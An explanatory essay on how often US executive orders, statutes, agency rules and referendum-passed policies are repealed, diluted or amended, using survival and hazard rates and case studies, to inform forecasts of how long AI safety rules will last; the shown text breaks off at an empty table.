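# How often technology regulations are reversed, and what that implies for AI safety rules

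## What counts as reversing a rule, and how is the rate measured?

Governments make rules for new technologies, and the companies that sell them make promises about them. Some of these rules last for generations, but legislatures repeal others, agencies rewrite them, courts strike them down, or officials stop enforcing them. Political scientists have studied this as repeal, termination, retrenchment or dismantling, in work on government agencies, welfare programmes and environmental law. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments and companies have written many AI safety rules since 2023, and some are already gone, including the 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The record of earlier rules is a sensible starting point for forecasting how long the rest will last, but the measured rate of reversal depends considerably on how one defines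 "lasted".

### Four kinds of rule

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order's legal force must come from the president's constitutional powers or from a power that Congress has delegated. The order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. A sitting president can modify or revoke it by signing another order, without consulting anyone. Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it, but a president who supports the order can veto the attempt. Congress can also protect an order by writing its terms into a statute. It did so with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to end those sanctions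 must now follow the procedure in the statute.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A president cannot repeal one alone, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, but a later legislature can. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes the constitutional principle that no legislature may bind its successors, so a clause declaring a statute unrepealable has no force. European Union directives and regulations also count as statutes here, despite the name "regulation", because the EU's legislature passes them.

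An agency regulation is a binding rule that a government agency makes under a statute. In the United States, the agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final text. It has to repeat these steps to rescind the rule. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, add that the agency must give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider the people who had relied on the old rule. A new administration can much more easily change or drop rules that its predecessor had not finished. Congress can bypass the agency process through the Congressional Review Act of 1996. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule is treated as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially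 the same", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company or industry that no law compels it to keep. The company can withdraw or reword the pledge at any time, without a public comment period. The main restraint is the reaction it expects from customers, staff and governments.

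### Ways a rule can fail

Repeal is the formal removal of a rule by the body that made it or by a higher one. When the rule is an executive order, this is called revocation. Repeal is the easiest failure to count because it leaves a dated document.

Dilution leaves the rule in force but narrows its scope, duties or penalties. One example is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa recalls in *Undoing Past Policies* that Republicans campaigned on repealing it for roughly a decade, won control of the whole federal government in 2016, and still failed. They did amend the law to cut the penalty for having no insurance to $0, but no list of repealed statutes includes that change.

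Delay postpones the date on which a rule's duties begin. Incoming presidents routinely order it. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* describes a memorandum from the start of the first Trump administration that told agencies to postpone by 60 days any published rules that had not yet taken effect, and to consider proposing longer delays. Courts have held that suspending a regulation's effective date amounts to amending or repealing it, Bowers and Sheffner write, so an agency generally needs to follow the full rulemaking procedure to do so.

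Non-enforcement means a rule stays in force but officials rarely investigate or penalise breaches. Usually no official text changes, so researchers who work from legal texts miss non-enforcement.

A court can also strike down all or part of a rule because its author lacked the power to make it or because it conflicts with a constitution or another higher law. The government that made the rule may still have fully supported it.

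Finally, preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* traces it to the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. It distinguishes express preemption, which is written into the federal law, from implied preemption, which courts infer from that law's structure and purpose. The state law may remain in the state's code, but it has no effect where federal law has displaced it.

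The choice among these can greatly change the result, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a US state passes a law on consumer drones in 2010. From 2011, every seller must test each model for collision safety, file the results with a state agency and pay a fine for any breach. The law's later history is as follows.

| What counts as the end | What happened | Age of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | In 2011 the legislature moves the start of the duties to 2013 | 1 year |
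| Dilution | In 2014 it exempts drones under two kilograms, which are most of the market | 4 years |
| Non-enforcement | In 2016 the agency loses its inspectors and stops issuing fines | 6 years |
| Court ruling | In 2018 a court strikes down the duty to file results | 8 years |
| Preemption | In 2019 Congress displaces all state rules on drone safety | 9 years |
| Repeal | In 2022 the legislature deletes the dead text | 12 years |

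The law lasted at least ten years if only repeal counts as a reversal, but it failed in its first year if any weakening counts. A drone seller would probably count only the three years from 2013 to 2016, when the duties applied and were enforced.

Real laws can show a similar spread. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) followed 19 EU environmental laws through 47 reforms. They looked for cuts in the number, scope and ambition of the laws, and of the individual instruments inside each law, such as a limit on one pollutant or a duty to report. They recorded five instances of what they call dismantling at the level of whole laws and 28 at the level of instruments. For example, the 2006 rewrite of the Bathing Water Directive removed 26 instruments, including mandatory values for acidity and phenols, and added ten, but the EU still had a Bathing Water Directive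 afterwards. Even this method covers only the wording of laws. Gravey and Jordan did not code changes in enforcement, which they thought very hard to interpret without close knowledge of each member state.

Counting formal acts can also overstate the number of reversals. Richards describes how President Obama in 2015 revoked his own earlier order on the federal government's energy use and replaced it with a broader one. A tally of revocations would count this as the end of a policy, although the policy had expanded.

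### From cases to rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting point. For example, the GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that Congress has overturned 42 agency rules under the Congressional Review Act. To turn that count into a rate, we have to divide it by the size of the reference class, which here is all the rules that Congress could have overturned.

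The choice of which class of cases to count can bias the rate. Herbert Kaufman's early study of whether US government agencies ever die looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments. Lewis (2002), in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*, objected that this could understate how often agencies in general come to an end. A narrow class may resemble the case at hand more closely, but it usually contains few cases, and a rate based on only six is unreliable. No formula gives the right width, so it helps to try several classes and see whether the forecast changes.

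Two further quantities describe the passage of time. The hazard rate is the chance that a rule still in force will end, or change, in the next year. The survival rate is the share of rules still in force after a given number of years. If the yearly hazard h is constant, a fraction 1 − h of the surviving rules gets through each year, and the share left after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a hazard of 1% a year, 95% of rules remain after five years (0.99^5 = 0.95). With a hazard of 4.5%, 79% remain (0.955^5 = 0.79). The gap widens with time, and after ten years the shares are 90% and 63%.

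Those two hazards are close to real estimates for US federal programmes. In a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a speaker summarises a study of these programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In the first ten years after enactment, a programme had a 1% chance each year of outright termination and a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying". Both figures describe the same programmes and differ only in what counts as failure, so the whole gap between 95% and 79% comes from the question that the drone law raised.

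A constant hazard is a simplification, and often a poor one. The same speaker puts the share of programmes that die within 20 years at about 15%, where a steady 1% would have removed 18%. The figures are round, but they imply a hazard nearer 0.6% in the second decade. Ragusa likewise reports, from research with Nate Birkhead on Congress since Reconstruction, that statutes face the greatest risk of repeal within ten years of passage and much less afterwards. Where the hazard varies, one multiplies the separate years together:

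S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

For executive orders, the timing matters more than the average, because presidents revoke their predecessors' orders more often than their own. If an order had a 2% chance of being revoked in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in the year a new president arrives, the average over a four-year cycle would be just under 7% a year. But an order signed shortly before the handover would have about a 20% chance of being revoked in the next twelve months.

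### Unfinished cases and famous ones

Many of the relevant rules are recent, and it is not yet known how long those still in force will last. Statisticians call these cases censored, because researchers know only that a rule has lasted at least, say, two years. Counting censored cases as rules that lasted makes rules look too durable, while excluding them makes rules look too fragile because short-lived rules are then over-represented in the sample.

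A reversal rate can account for rules of different ages by counting each rule only for the years in which anyone has observed it. Suppose four rules date from ten years ago and six from two years ago. Of the older four, one ended in its third year, one in its eighth, and two survive. Of the younger six, one ended in its second year. The older rules supply 3 + 8 + 10 + 10 = 31 years of exposure and the younger ones supply 12, so the hazard is 3 endings in 43 rule-years, or 7% a year. At that rate only 49% of rules would last ten years, although 70% of the rules in this example are still in force. Allowing for censoring has changed conclusions from real data too. Lewis notes that Daniel Carpenter, after doing so in a reanalysis of part of Kaufman's data, argued that older agencies were not necessarily more likely to be terminated.

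The cases people remember are a worse sample than any database. People who think of repeal tend to think of landmark cases, such as the end of the Glass-Steagall banking law or of the national speed limit, which Ragusa lists among the successes of the Republican congresses of the late 1990s. He also points out that Congress repeals very few statutes compared with the number it enacts. Famous cases can also make repeal seem rarer than it is. The Niskanen Center's speaker says people believe government programmes last forever because they look at survivors like Social Security and do not see the boring ones that ended.

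Researchers can have good reasons to build the same fault into a study. Gravey and Jordan wanted to know whether the EU ever dismantles its own policies, so they chose 19 laws that politicians had openly targeted for cuts and that the EU had then reformed at least once. They found that the EU had cut 16 of them in some way. They say the sample need not represent EU law as a whole, and 16 out of 19 would be a very misleading base rate for environmental laws.

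### Survival, persistence and merit

A rule can survive for decades and still make little difference if something like it would have come into force anyway. Counterfactual persistence measures how much more likely a policy is to be in force years later because it passed instead of failing. Suppose that 85% of a set of narrowly passed laws are in force after 20 years, and that 30% of a matching set of narrowly defeated ones have passed at a later attempt by then. The survival rate is 85%, but the counterfactual persistence is 55 percentage points (85 minus 30).

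Estimating the effect of passing a measure requires cases where it passed or failed almost by chance. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) compared US municipalities where a land conservation referendum just passed with those where one just failed, reasoning that places a few votes apart are otherwise alike. Municipalities where the measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums on average. Defeat often leads to another attempt, which a survival rate alone doesn't capture.

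None of these measures shows whether a rule was good. Executive orders set up the camps in which the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and those orders would have been no better if they had lasted longer. Lawyers are also suspicious of durability for its own sake. Levinson and Sachs describe scholarship and court decisions that condemn attempts to make statutes unrepealable, on the ground that a present majority has no right to bind a future one. Repeal is no better as a sign of quality. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective; repeal depended far more on whether the majority party was united and had newly come to power after a long spell in the minority.

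## How often do presidents revoke earlier executive orders?

A US president can revoke any earlier executive order with a signature, but presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the orders signed since 1937. Many of those orders were routine, so that share is a poor predictor of whether a president will revoke an order that the two parties disagree about.

### The long-run rate

The main early study, *To Revoke or Not Revoke* by the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017), applied survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. This set of statistical methods estimates how an order's risk of being revoked changes over time and what raises or lowers it. Thrower tested factors fixed on the day of signing, such as whether the other party controlled Congress, and factors that could change afterward, such as how far the sitting president's views were from those of the president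 who signed the order.

Thrower's results fitted the theory that presidents revoke the orders they most disagree with. Orders signed while the president and Congress were in conflict lasted longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to the higher quality of such orders and the wider agreement behind them. A president who expects Congress to retaliate has a reason to write a moderate order, which the next president has less to gain from revoking.

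The political scientists Lowande and Poznansky then corrected Thrower's data and extended them to 18 January 2021 in *Executive Action that Lasts*. Their data cover about 6,500 orders and about 1,600 revocations, which they took from official tables recording what later happened to each order. They found 20 revocations missing from the original data and 65 credited to the wrong president, mostly because the data were coded by calendar year and presidents change office partway through a year. With the errors fixed, Thrower's original models gave broadly similar results.

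Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had never revoked 74% of executive orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those that create medals. They also estimated an average chance of 11% that a president would revoke an order during the next full presidential term after the one in which it was signed, or about 2.9% a year if spread evenly over four years. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed under unified government, when one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress. If half of all orders faced a successor from the other party, these figures would imply a risk of roughly 13% for those orders and 9% for the rest.

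These effects are less certain than the simple shares. Lowande and Poznansky started with survival models like Thrower's but gave them up as their main method, because adding or dropping control variables could make almost any of the political factors appear to raise the risk of revocation, lower it or make no difference. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best.

They suspect one cause is that revocations are not independent events. In 1986 President Reagan signed a single order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Also, when an order has been amended several times, a later president who wants to revoke it has to revoke the amendments too. A model that treats each revocation as a separate decision can count one political choice hundreds of times. Looking only at the next presidential term avoids some of this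 overcounting, including the mass revocations of decades-old orders, but it covers only about the first one to seven years of an order's life.

*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on a narrower set of orders, reports a somewhat higher total. It finds that presidents revoked 32.9% of the 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued from 1955 to 2013 and substantively amended 11.2%. The revocations include cases where a new order replaced the whole content of an old one under another label. The average chance of revocation in any given year was only 1.1%. This is well below the 2.9% implied for the next presidential term, partly because it averages over every year of an order's life, including decades when nobody had a reason to change it.

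### Orders whose effects outlast them

To explain why some orders survive presidents who dislike them, Lowande and Poznansky separate a policy, which states what the government should do, from its outcome, which is what happened. They call an outcome "immutable" when reversing it would be impractical or much more expensive than leaving it alone. If a president sells federal land or releases secret files, a successor can revoke the order but will struggle to get the land back and cannot make the files secret again.

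They coded an order as having immutable outcomes if it did at least one of the following:

- released assets or personnel that the government could not recover, for example by selling land or declassifying documents
- physically moved or altered property, for example by building a military base
- designated assets or personnel for a specific purpose, for example by setting aside land as a wildlife refuge

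An order that only set up a task force or asked for recommendations did not count, even if it later led to something permanent. They wrote a program that classified about 63% of the orders by looking for phrases in the titles, such as "blocking property" for orders that counted and "advisory committee" for orders that did not. They read the remaining 2,429 orders themselves, without seeing the date or the president's name. In a trial on 200 orders, two coders working separately agreed 88.5% of the time.

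About 41% of orders had outcomes that met the definition of immutable. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. A gap of about 6.6 percentage points over the next presidential term remained when the model accounted for political conditions. One acknowledged weakness is that the method assumes officials carried out every order. An order that transferred land in 1940 may also have survived simply because its work was finished by 1941, so its survival tells us little about how long a continuing duty would last. The 30% figure is therefore the better starting point for orders that require agencies to keep doing something. Most technology orders are probably of this kind, since only 9.6% of the 104 in the data had immutable outcomes, compared with 73% of transport orders.

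An order can keep its effects after it loses its legal force, as happened with President Obama's 2015 order on surplus military equipment. The US government has passed such equipment to local police since 1997, and the programme became controversial in 2014 after police in Ferguson, Missouri, appeared with some of it. Obama's order recalled tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers, and barred the distribution of .50-calibre weapons. Police departments gave up the recalled equipment within six months. The military had no use for most of it and storage was costly, so the Defense Department usually scrapped it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armoured vehicles in target practice.

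President Trump revoked the order in full in 2017. According to Lowande and Poznansky, this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment. No .50-calibre weapons were sent out, and the amount of equipment in circulation did not generally rise. Much of the recalled stock no longer existed, and departments that wanted replacements would have had to pay for shipping again, knowing that the next president might recall the equipment again. The order's main effects therefore outlasted the two years that a table of revocations would show.

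An executive order can also fail without being revoked. On his second day in office in 2009, Obama ordered the Guantanamo Bay prison, which then held about 240 detainees, to be closed within a year. Congress restricted transfers, and evidence obtained by coercion made trials difficult. Nobody had revoked the order by the time he left office, but the prison was still open.

### Why contested orders face a higher risk

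The official tables are full of orders that no later president would bother to revoke. In late 1937, for example, the Federal Register lists three consecutive orders exempting Charles H. Hastings, Luther S. Cannon and Frank L. Boyd from compulsory retirement. The order just before them transferred land for a fish hatchery. In a tally of unrevoked orders, each of these counts as much as an order on climate policy or immigration.

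Suppose 80 of every 100 orders are routine and have a 5% chance of revocation in the next presidential term, while the other 20 are contested and have a 35% chance. The average is 11%, the same as the real figure, but applying it to a contested order would understate the risk by a factor of about three. Nobody has measured the true split, but *Between Two Fires* reports that orders were more likely to change if they were mentioned in the *New York Times* or covered subjects the public considered important when they were signed. It also reports that presidents were most likely to revoke the orders furthest from their own views.

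The Mexico City policy, which denies US aid money to foreign organisations that provide abortions, is an extreme case. Reagan introduced it in 1984. The presidency has changed party six times since then, and each time the new president has reversed his predecessor's position. An average across all orders is a poor guide to a single dispute like this one.

The average also combines periods with different mixes of orders. Until the early 1950s, most executive orders had immutable outcomes by Lowande and Poznansky's definition. Since the Reagan administration, only about one in five orders has had such outcomes, so most modern orders are of the kind that successors revoke more often.

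Recent handovers between the parties suggest that presidents' habits have changed too. The table shows how many of his predecessor's orders each new president revoked in his first year. The first three counts come from *Between Two Fires*, and the last from The Washington Times (2026).

| New president | Orders signed by predecessor | Revoked in first year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 364 | 25 | 7% |
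| Barack Obama, 2009 | 291 | 9 | 3% |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 276 | 11 | 4% |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 162 | 104 | 64% |

The table omits President Biden's term, which falls in between. By January 2025, presidents had revoked 72 of the 220 orders from Trump's first term (33%), and Biden made many of those revocations. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked 67 of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110 on AI (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The text in the Federal Register (2025) calls these revocations "the first of many steps". He left other orders in place that day, including sanctions on Belarus and an order adding measles to the list of diseases that can justify quarantine. Biden's contested orders therefore probably faced a risk of revocation higher than 64%.

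Two handovers are too few to show whether the revocations of 2025 were exceptional or set a pattern. If they were exceptional, the long-run figures remain a fair guide after adjusting for how contested an order is. If they set a pattern, a president who signs a partisan order today should expect it to be revoked when the other party takes office. Still, the pre-2021 rates now look too low for partisan orders.

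### Stem cells, encryption and pathogen research

Three technology policies show what these rates can miss. Presidents made much of this policy through speeches, White House guidance and agency rules, which do not appear in a database of executive orders. The three examples are well known, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate.

The limits on stem-cell research ended as one would expect from the statistics. Since 1996, Congress's annual spending laws have barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. In August 2000, the Clinton administration published guidelines that would have let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, pay for work on stem cells that private laboratories had already taken from embryos. President Bush replaced this plan before any grants went out. On 9 August 2001, he announced in a televised speech that federal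 money could support work only on stem-cell lines that existed by that date.

Congress voted to loosen the limits in 2006 and again in 2007, and Bush vetoed both bills. With the second veto, he issued an executive order encouraging research on alternatives to destroying embryos. On 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office, Obama revoked both that order and the 2001 policy. The limits had lasted seven years and seven months, and without Bush's vetoes they would have been loosened sooner. Obama's order lasted longer. A federal judge briefly halted the new funding in 2010, but the government won the case, and Trump left the order in place throughout his first term. The clause in the spending laws has outlasted all of these policies, and presidents of both parties have signed it every year.

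President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption exports survived, but most of the restrictions disappeared. The US government had long treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. On 15 November 1996 Clinton signed the order, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls. The new rules were still strict, and companies could export products of moderate strength fairly freely only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

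The same administration then dismantled much of this system through agency regulation, which counts as dilution in the terms used for other rules. At the end of 1998 the Commerce Department dropped the key-recovery condition for products of moderate strength. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review. It removed that review for most mass-market products in 2010. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges had ruled against the controls on free-speech grounds, in a decision the court later withdrew for rehearing. Clinton's next three successors left his order in place, so it counts as a survivor in a study of revocations up to January 2021, even though the main restrictions lasted little more than three years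 after he signed it.

Policy on high-risk pathogen research has passed from one administration to another more often, and has become stricter over time. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies, which give a pathogen new properties. In January 2017, shortly before leaving office, it set out the kind of review an agency would have to adopt before funding could resume. The NIH lifted the pause that December, under Trump, when its parent department adopted such a review. The pause had lasted three years and two months, and it ended on terms that the Obama administration had largely written.

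Biden's White House published a broader oversight policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an order that halted funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days. WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026) reported that the replacement was released on 29 July 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline.

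The new policy goes further than earlier policies. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, it applies to all pathogens instead of a fixed list and bars federal funding for seven categories of research that earlier policies would have sent for review. An independent board takes over assessments from the funding agencies. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation still worry that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

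A count of reversals would not distinguish between the end of the 2014 pause, which allowed research to resume, and the replacement of the 2024 policy, which stopped more of it. The 2026 policy has the same weakness as its predecessors, because another administration can replace it without a vote in Congress. The government plans to seek legislation on privately funded research, which a funding ban cannot restrict.

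## How often do legislatures repeal or rewrite laws?

Undoing a US federal statute takes a majority in each chamber of Congress and usually the president's signature, and statutes tend to last longer than contested executive orders. Policies that voters narrowly approved in state referendums seem to last longer still. This evidence comes from studies of quite different kinds of policy, so a forecaster has to decide which kind a new law most resembles.

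### Programmes and agencies

Berry, Burden and Howell studied 2,059 domestic programmes that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. In its first decade, a programme had about a 1% chance each year of being terminated, and a 4% to 5% chance of being either terminated or restructured into a different form. Programmes were at greater risk once the party balance in Congress had shifted away from what it was when they were enacted.

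These rates suggest that about 55% to 60% of programmes change or die within 20 years. The speaker who reported the rates in the Niskanen Center's discussion overstated this by remarking that every programme mutates or dies in that time. At a steady 4% a year, the share would be 56% (1 − 0.96^20), and at 5% it would be 64%. If the risk fell in the second decade, as it did for termination, the share would be closer to half. For 95% of programmes to change or die within 20 years, the risk would have to rise from about 4.5% a year in the first decade to about 22% a year in the second.

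Results vary even more across studies of government agencies. Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside cabinet departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 had died by 1973, or 15%. As a share of all 421 agencies he counted across the two years, the 27 deaths come to only 6%, which made agencies look almost permanent. That lower rate includes 246 agencies that did not yet exist in 1923, some of which were quite new in 1973.

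Kaufman also missed any agency that the government created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, because he compared only those two years. These included many agencies from the New Deal and the Second World War. David Lewis avoided this problem by tracking agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their first year, and found that 62% of them had ended.

Lewis's figure is the better estimate of how often agencies are abolished, but it would overstate how often rules are repealed. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the commission's power to license nuclear reactors to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so reactor operators still needed a licence.

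### Repeals of major laws

No government office publishes a list of repeals, so Ragusa and Birkhead compiled one using historical newspapers, reference books and other texts from each period. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) reports 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per two-year Congress. The list includes the repeal of several tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

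If 200 major laws were in force in a typical year, 89 repeals in 135 years would mean a repeal rate of 0.33% a year. With 500 laws, it would be 0.13%. The list is more useful for showing when repeals happen than for estimating how often.

The majorities most likely to repeal laws are united and "newly ascendant", Ragusa's term for a party that has won Congress after a long time in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it dislikes, and its candidates have often campaigned on repealing them. Unity and long exclusion from power each strengthen the other's effect, according to *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa's summary of the research on the LegBranch blog. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, after rarely controlling either for four decades, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal in Ragusa's model (an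 increase of 208%). For a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Unified control of the presidency and Congress only weakly predicted repeal by itself, even though it removes the threat of a veto. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

Ragusa gives three reasons why repeal is harder than enactment:

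- The authors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have a majority. A straight repeal offers only a choice between the law and whatever came before it, so there is less to trade.
- A law creates beneficiaries who will fight to keep it, while the gains from ending it are often spread thinly across the public.
- The party that passed the law treats it as part of its reputation and resists repeal even if the law works badly.

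Ragusa and Birkhead also sorted 60 years of bills into repeals, amendments, reauthorisations, appropriations and new laws. After they controlled for other features of the bills, repeals were the least likely of the five to pass either chamber.

### The first ten years

The risk of repeal also depends on a law's age. For an earlier study, Ragusa tracked what later Congresses did to landmark laws enacted from 1951 to 2006. His LegBranch article *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, written before the 2010 midterm elections, reports that the risk rose until about the fifth Congress after enactment, or roughly ten years, and then fell steadily.

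In Ragusa's study, the risk of repeal was still rising after a law's first few years, so the findings don't support the claim, sometimes drawn from them, that a law is safest once it has survived that period. They also conflict with one of his later forecasts. In late 2024, Ragusa wrote that if the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, survived the Congress of 2025–26, their risk of repeal would drop dramatically from 2027. Both laws date from 2022, so by his earlier curve their risk would keep rising until about 2032.

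A falling risk of repeal after year ten does not prove that laws become entrenched, either. Suppose half the laws in a group are contested and have an 8% chance of repeal each year, while the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average risk starts at 4.25% and falls to 1.8% after 20 years because most of the contested laws have been repealed, but each surviving contested law still has an 8% risk. Ragusa's explanation, that beneficiaries organise to defend older laws, may well be right. Still, a forecaster should be cautious about giving an old and bitterly disputed law the average risk for its age.

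Ragusa's study of landmark laws counted a law as repealed once Congress had repealed any one of its provisions. He used his model to estimate the chance of some repeal of the Affordable Care Act in the next Congress, which was 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. If they then also won the presidency in 2012, the chance for the following Congress was 69%. These estimates are high mainly because he assumed the act had about 1,300 provisions. If each provision had an independent 0.1% chance of repeal in a given Congress, the chance of losing at least one would be 73%, compared with 2% for a law with 20 provisions.

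In April 2011, after Republicans won the House, Congress repealed a provision of the Affordable Care Act that required businesses to file tax forms on suppliers they paid more than $600. Under Ragusa's definition, the law had failed after 13 months. Most people would say it survived, since the drive to repeal the whole law collapsed in 2017.

The two laws of 2022 have also escaped formal repeal, but that did not protect all the companies relying on their tax credits, such as those building wind farms. Ragusa correctly expected both laws to avoid wholesale repeal, partly because many Republicans represented districts that received the money. Eighteen House Republicans had also asked their leader not to rush to repeal the energy tax credits. In July 2025 Congress kept the Inflation Reduction Act but ended its tax credit for new electric cars that September and set early end dates for the wind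 and solar credits. The same bill made the tax credit for chip factories more generous.

### Laws that Congress amends

Congress amends laws far more often than it repeals them, and the conditions that protect a law from repeal may not protect it from amendment. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant federal laws lasted before a later law changed them. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions lasted less time than laws written by strong, unified ones, which can write a law they like and build in protection against later change. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Maltzman's follow-up project found that laws were also amended sooner if they passed under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress.

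Ragusa, by contrast, studied the repeal of landmark laws and found that those passed under divided government were more durable, although the difference appeared only when he followed the laws for long enough. Thrower likewise found that executive orders signed during conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer.

Both findings could be true. When two parties write a law together, neither gets quite what it wanted, so each has changes to propose when its position improves. But each also got something it wants to keep, so neither has much reason to repeal the whole law. That would make a bipartisan law less likely to be repealed but more likely to be revised. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and differences in their samples could also explain the conflict.

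An amended law has not necessarily been weakened. Maltzman and Shipan wanted to know how long the original bargain held, so they counted changes that strengthened a law as well as those that cut it back. Their work therefore does not show how often laws are weakened. It is more useful for judging whether a law will keep its exact terms, which might matter to a company deciding what to spend on compliance. According to the Grantome summary, companies will hold back such spending if they expect Congress to rescind or revise the law, so even the expectation of a reversal can reduce a law's effect.

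### What a narrow win changes

None of these studies shows what would have happened if a law had failed. Popular laws are more likely both to pass and to last, so comparing laws that passed with laws that failed would mix the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff dealt with this by studying more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints his abstract.

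Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, a method for cases in which a score just above a fixed line triggers some treatment and a score just below it does not. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) gives elections to the US House as a standard example. Here the score is the share of voters in favour, the line is usually 50%, and the treatment is the policy becoming law. The method works as follows:

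1. Collect the referendums that finished close to the line. Freitas-Groff took those within 2.5 percentage points of it.
2. For each one, record whether the policy was in force after a chosen number of years, whether it originally passed or failed.
3. Among the measures that passed, estimate how the share in force varies with the vote, and extend that estimate down to the line. Do the same from below for those that failed.
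4. Subtract the estimate from below from the estimate from above. The gap at the line is the effect of passing.

This design works if nothing else relevant changes abruptly at 50%, which is plausible when chance events like the weather on polling day can decide a vote. It would fail if campaigners could control the count precisely enough to choose whether they narrowly won or lost.

Freitas-Groff found that passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the rejected policies passed later, within a few years or decades, after which the share in force levelled off. So about half of the policies that narrowly passed and were in force 100 years later would probably have been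 in force even if they had narrowly lost the first vote.

The figure for losers reflects later attempts, so the 40-point gap is the effect of winning one vote when supporters remain free to try again. Winning would matter more if they would not have tried again. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* describes the same problem in House elections, where a party that narrowly loses a seat may win it back two years later. Gill and colleagues found that towns where a land conservation referendum barely failed went on to pass about 0.28 more such measures than towns where one barely passed. Freitas-Groff adjusted for repeat attempts and estimated the effect of a successful campaign at about 60 points, on the fairly strong assumption that a first win and a later win have the same effect.

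Charities that fund policy campaigns have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks 50 to 100 years is a better figure for most issues. That seems a fair reading of the central estimate, but the evidence for such long periods comes from old votes. Only votes held by the early 1920s could have a 100-year record by 2023, so most of the 800 policies provide no data for the last points on the curve.

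Close referendums also differ from ordinary statutes because legislators in some states cannot freely repeal a law that voters passed. California's legislature, for example, generally needs voters' approval to do so. This probably helps narrowly passed measures stay in force, although it cannot be the whole explanation. Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute that gave Freitas-Groff a fellowship, says he replicated the general result with congressional legislation and referendums in other countries. Those samples were much smaller and covered shorter periods.

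The evidence is less direct for measures whose votes were not close. Results were similar in states that require a supermajority, but in a simulation, passing a policy with more than 55% support had about a quarter less effect after 100 years, because popular proposals that fail are more likely to return and pass.

### Why the rates differ

| Cases | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
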